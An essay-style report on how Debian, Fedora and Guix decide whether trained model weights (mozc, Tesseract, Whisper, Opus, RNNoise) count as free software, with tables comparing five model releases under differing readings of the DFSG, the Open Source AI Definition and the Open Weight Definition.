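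Google's mozc is one of the Japanese input methods that rely on a trained model. Osamu Aoki (2019), in *Concern for: A humble draft policy on "deep learning v.s. freedom"*, told Zhou that only Google had the original training data. Debian put mozc in main because the model's learned numbers had a BSD licence. Aoki wrote, "We never asked how they are originally made." Zhou's draft policy would have removed mozc from main.

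Aoki's other example was unidic-mecab, a Japanese dictionary in main with 2.2 gigabytes of text and learned numbers. Its makers used a collection of texts sold on expensive DVDs, with limits on use and redistribution. Debian can't distribute that collection, but anyone can use a free tool to train the dictionary further on their own text. Aoki thought that option was enough to make the dictionary free. Mozc is a harder case, because Aoki wasn't sure people could easily retrain its data consistently.

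Zhou's later policy kept mozc in main through its list of exceptions. As Aoki understood it in 2025, the policy did so by treating mozc as something other than an AI model. This classification is convenient but hard to justify, because mozc's numbers come from training, like the spam filter's weights.

Debian's new review team has since examined mozc. Debian's *mozc 3.33.6133+ds1-0.1* (2026) shows that a reviewer accepted a new version into main at the end of September 2026 and listed seven faults. Five concerned licensing, including the packager's failure to credit the person who adapted some icons. None of the seven concerned training data. Evidently a careful person can apply the guidelines to mozc without asking for its training data, though the reviewer did not rule that the data were unnecessary.

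Ansgar listed other software that Debian would probably have to remove under Zhou's rule, including the image recognition library OpenCV and Tesseract, which reads text from images. Tesseract's training text and fonts are missing. Jonas Smedegaard pointed to a Debian bug report that was optimistic about whether the data were free. But he also pointed to a comment from Tesseract's developers that the data were "all the WWW", and to other comments that mentioned non-free fonts.

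Matthias Urlichs, one of Zhou's sponsors, argued that people can't reproduce Tesseract's models unless Debian distributes the data, which would then need a suitable licence. Ansgar replied that Debian doesn't require all the data needed to recreate a work from scratch. Each applied the guidelines correctly under their own definition of source, so the guidelines alone could not settle the argument.

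Ansgar was less sure about the speech programs Festival and Flite, and listed them only as possible removals, with a link to a voice file for each. All these packages were in Debian in spring 2025, and the project has not since adopted a rule that would move them.

A reviewer can also fail to notice that a package contains a neural network. RNNoise, a library that removes background noise from speech, has a model that is not completely open. *RNNoise's model and DFSG* (2021) includes a search of Debian's source code for a sequence of numbers from the model, which found packages that already contained the model.

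### Stricter treatment of newer packages

In 2023 Petter Reinholdtsen tried to package OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper. Its weights have an MIT licence, but Zhou pointed out that some of the training data did not allow commercial use, so the unofficial policy advised against uploading the weights. Reinholdtsen submitted the program to contrib, and the FTP Masters rejected it for another reason. Reinholdtsen (2023) reported in *Bug#1034091* that they said "some sources" appeared to be missing and asked how to recreate two text files of about 50,000 lines, which seemed to be some kind of vocabulary.

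The reviewer, Thorsten Alteholz, doubted that files of unknown origin could go even into non-free. Reinholdtsen objected that OpenAI had published them under the MIT licence, and that packagers normally accept a licence at face value unless they have reason to doubt it. Whisper's rejection from contrib is hard to reconcile with mozc's place in main, since in both cases a company released files under a free licence without the material it had made them from. However, mozc was already in main by 2019, and reviewers may examine a new package more closely than one that Debian has shipped for years.

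Debian later accepted whisper.cpp, another program for running the same model, in January 2026. Reinholdtsen (2026) wrote in *Bug#1064101* that the program might have needed to go into non-free because it can't work without a model trained on unknown content. Accepting the program doesn't settle whether the model is free.

Opus, a widely used audio format, is a more favourable case. IOhannes, who describes it in *ML-policy in action?* (2024), maintained the Opus package when the developers added neural networks. The developers had published the training code and a list of datasets, all under free licences. The datasets came to about 80 gigabytes compressed. But the release itself contained only the weights, as machine-generated C code. IOhannes thought the package was free, although the developers had said vaguely that somebody might have to assemble the training data by hand.

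The archive team's old list of reasons for rejection lists machine-generated code without its original, such as compressed JavaScript, as a problem. IOhannes wanted to follow Zhou's unofficial rules for rebuilding models and searched Debian's source code for a package that already did so, but there was still none five years after Zhou's first draft.

### Where the training data must be

Zhou's 2025 resolution could have made such decisions more consistent, but only if its supporters had agreed on what it meant. It excluded models released "without original training data or program". Ian Jackson, who supported it, took this to require that both the data and the training program be in main. He admitted that people could read the phrase in other ways, but thought Debian's members and reviewers would understand it.

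On LWN, geofft was surprised by Jackson's reading, especially for very large datasets. An explanation accompanying the proposal described the excluded data as "private, proprietary, or inaccessible to the public". Much public data is not free, such as code whose licence forbids commercial use. A model trained on that code would fail under Jackson's reading but might pass under one that required only public access. A middle reading could require the data to be free but allow it to stay on somebody else's server.

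The three readings give different results for packages that Debian already has.

| Package | Data and program in main | Free data, kept anywhere | Public data, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gnubg | fails until somebody packages the data and settles their legal status | depends on whether records of games need a licence | passes |
| Opus | fails until somebody packages about 80 gigabytes of data | passes, if the developers document the training fully | passes, on the same condition |
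| mozc | fails | fails | fails |

Only mozc gets the same verdict each time. Jackson's reading fits the rest of Debian's rules best, because Debian doesn't let a package in main leave its source code on another website. But geofft wanted the proposal's supporters to clarify the point before a vote, expecting it to be one of the first practical problems for any serious attempt at a freer language model.

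The resolution was also unclear about which files it covered. Debian's published text refers to "a particular type of files as explained above", but no explanation comes before it. Jackson asked whether the vote would include the appendices, which give the background. Aoki wanted the text to say what was not an AI model, and to mention the list of exceptions that protected mozc.

Ansgar asked what the rule would mean for other numbers of uncertain origin, such as an S-box, a fixed table that a cipher uses to scramble data. People don't normally call an S-box an AI model, but a user may be just as unable to find out how its values were chosen. If the rule requires a table of numbers to have a known origin, S-boxes may fail too, but if it applies only to numbers that a computer learned from examples, mozc should not be exempt.

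Simon McVittie asked how many packages in main the rule would affect. Debian usually expects such an estimate before it changes its policy, but nobody had one. Debian 13 was also close to release, and McVittie asked whether the rule would force packages out immediately or only from the next version. The answers would have affected which packages stayed in main, though not whether a model is free in principle.

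### Fedora and Guix

Fedora avoids nearly all of this by treating weights as content. In the discussion that kaitlynabdo started, one person replied that an acceptable licence was enough if the weights were useful and worked with Fedora's software. In 2024, someone replying on Fedora's legal mailing list also favoured calling weights content, and Fedora's current policy does so.

Under this policy, reviewers read the licence, and Red Hat's licensing specialists normally settle doubtful cases. Reviewers don't have to find out where gnubg's games came from or what Google keeps internally, so two of them should rarely disagree. The disadvantage is that Fedora's verdict doesn't distinguish a model whose data anyone can read from one whose data are secret. Participants were less certain about programs that download their weights on first use. One called this possibly "iffy", while another compared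 it to games that fetch their level files.

Prior (2023), in *Guidelines for pre-trained ML model weight binaries*, found little about weights in the GNU Project's guidelines, which Guix follows and which might be expected to make it stricter than Fedora. Prior asked the Free Software Foundation for help, but Simon Tournier, another participant, had asked it the same question years earlier and never got an answer.

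Tournier thought Guix should judge weights by their licence, like pictures or translated text. Scientists produce reference genomes by processing a great deal of data, and Guix already packages them without repeating that work. Tournier would have welcomed retraining where it was affordable but didn't want to require it. Kyle objected that compressed results can hide mistakes in the underlying data.

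Nathan Dehnel was uncomfortable with weights that came without training data, because they could hide a back door. Tournier hoped that researchers would develop formal ways to check a model's training. Dehnel replied that in the 1980s few users could compile a whole system or check that a binary matched its source, but free software developers insisted on source code anyway, and better tools later made those checks practical. This is a good argument against giving up on training data just because retraining is expensive today, but it doesn't help Guix decide what to ship in the meantime.

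In Prior's discussion, Jack Hill noted that Guix already included RNNoise, whose weights appeared to have a BSD licence. In May 2023, zamfofex quoted a message whose writer called neural networks a threat to users' autonomy, but acknowledged that Guix had no guidelines for them and suggested starting case by case. In March 2025, a user in the project's chat thought the discussion had ended without a consensus (Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025)). Guix has since recorded formal decisions in numbered documents, but none of the first five concerns weights.

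Debian and Guix have both included RNNoise's model, but they agree in practice only because neither project has decided whether its training data matter.

### Five releases under four rules

The same disagreements appear when people apply the guidelines to well-known models. In the table below, the strict DFSG is Jackson's reading, which requires a free licence and the data and training program in main. The loose DFSG requires a free licence and accepts the weights as source, which is roughly how Debian accepted mozc. The other two rules are the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) and the Open Weight Definition (OWD).

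Olmicro is Ai2's newest Olmo release. The verdicts in the table are based on the assumption that Olmicro has the same Apache 2.0 licence as earlier Olmo models, and that Comma's weights are also under Apache 2.0. No organisation has issued these verdicts.

| Release | DFSG, strict | DFSG, loose | OSAID | OWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | fails: licence and data | fails: licence | fails: licence and data information | fails: licence |
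| Kimi K3.1 Pro | fails: data | fails, if it has K3's licence | fails: data information | fails, if it has K3's licence |
| gpt-oss | fails: data | passes, if the usage policy is not a condition | fails: data information and training code | passes, if the usage policy is not a condition |
| Olmicro | fails: much of the data has no free licence | passes | probably passes | passes |
| Comma | fails: data not in main | passes | probably passes | passes |

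Llama 4 fails all four tests because of Meta's licence, regardless of what counts as its source. K3.1 Pro also fails all four if Moonshot kept K3's terms for large model hosts. If Moonshot switched to the plain MIT licence, the model would pass the OWD and a loose reading of the DFSG. That change would give users more rights but no more information about the training data.

With gpt-oss, people disagree about guideline 2 itself. Someone who accepts weights as source has no further objection under that guideline, while someone who agrees with Zhou considers the weights a binary released without its source. Even people who accept weights as source could disagree about this model. Hartman's draft would reject the weights if OpenAI kept a form that its own engineers preferred to modify, and OpenAI probably still has its training data. The model fails the OSAID because OpenAI has published neither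 the training code nor a detailed description of the data.

According to an appendix to Zhou's proposal on Debian's website, a model released without its data may comply with the OSAID but fail the proposal. Olmicro is a related case, although Ai2 did publish its data. Publishing the text satisfies the OSAID's information requirement, but Debian could not redistribute web pages whose authors never gave permission. Olmicro would pass if the proposal required only that the data be public.

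Comma fails the strict DFSG only because nobody has put its training text into Debian. Its makers chose text under free licences, so it would pass if the data could stay on another server. Depending on which of the three readings of Zhou's phrase is used, the guidelines admit none of these five models, only Comma, or both Comma and Olmicro. People can reach these different verdicts even if they agree on the facts and on whether training data are source.

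The loose DFSG and the OWD agree on all five releases, as expected, since they share most of their text. Almost every disagreement in the table is about the source. The licence guidelines give nearly the same result whoever applies them, except for gpt-oss, where people might disagree about OpenAI's usage policy.

### What an outsider can check

It is generally easier to confirm that a model fails than that it passes. Anyone can read Meta's licence and see that it excludes some users, or look in Debian's archive and see that Comma's training text isn't there. An outsider can also confirm, without trusting OpenAI, that the company has published neither the data for gpt-oss nor a full description of them.

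A pass under the strict DFSG would be harder to confirm. If someone packaged Comma's data, a reviewer could check a sample of the licences. But unless the reviewer retrained the model, they would have to trust that Kandpal and colleagues had trained it only on that text.

Under the OSAID, outsiders can see whether a developer has described the data and whether the training code runs. They usually can't tell whether the description is complete when some of the data are private. If the spam filter's author described 49,000 of the 50,000 emails and left out a thousand taken from a hospital, a reader would have no obvious way to notice.

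A reviewer needs almost no trust to apply the loose DFSG in its simplest form, because they can read the licence and load the weights. They need much more if the weights must also be the form the makers prefer, as Hartman proposed. Even gnubg's packager misjudged what was available.

The OWD has a milder version of the same problem. Outsiders can download the weights and confirm that they work, but the weights must also be in the form that a practitioner would use. A company could publish a slightly worse version than the one on its own servers, and outsiders could compare the two only if the company also sold access to the better one. For gpt-oss, both passing verdicts also depend on OpenAI's view of its usage policy, which nobody outside the company can determine by reading the Apache licence.
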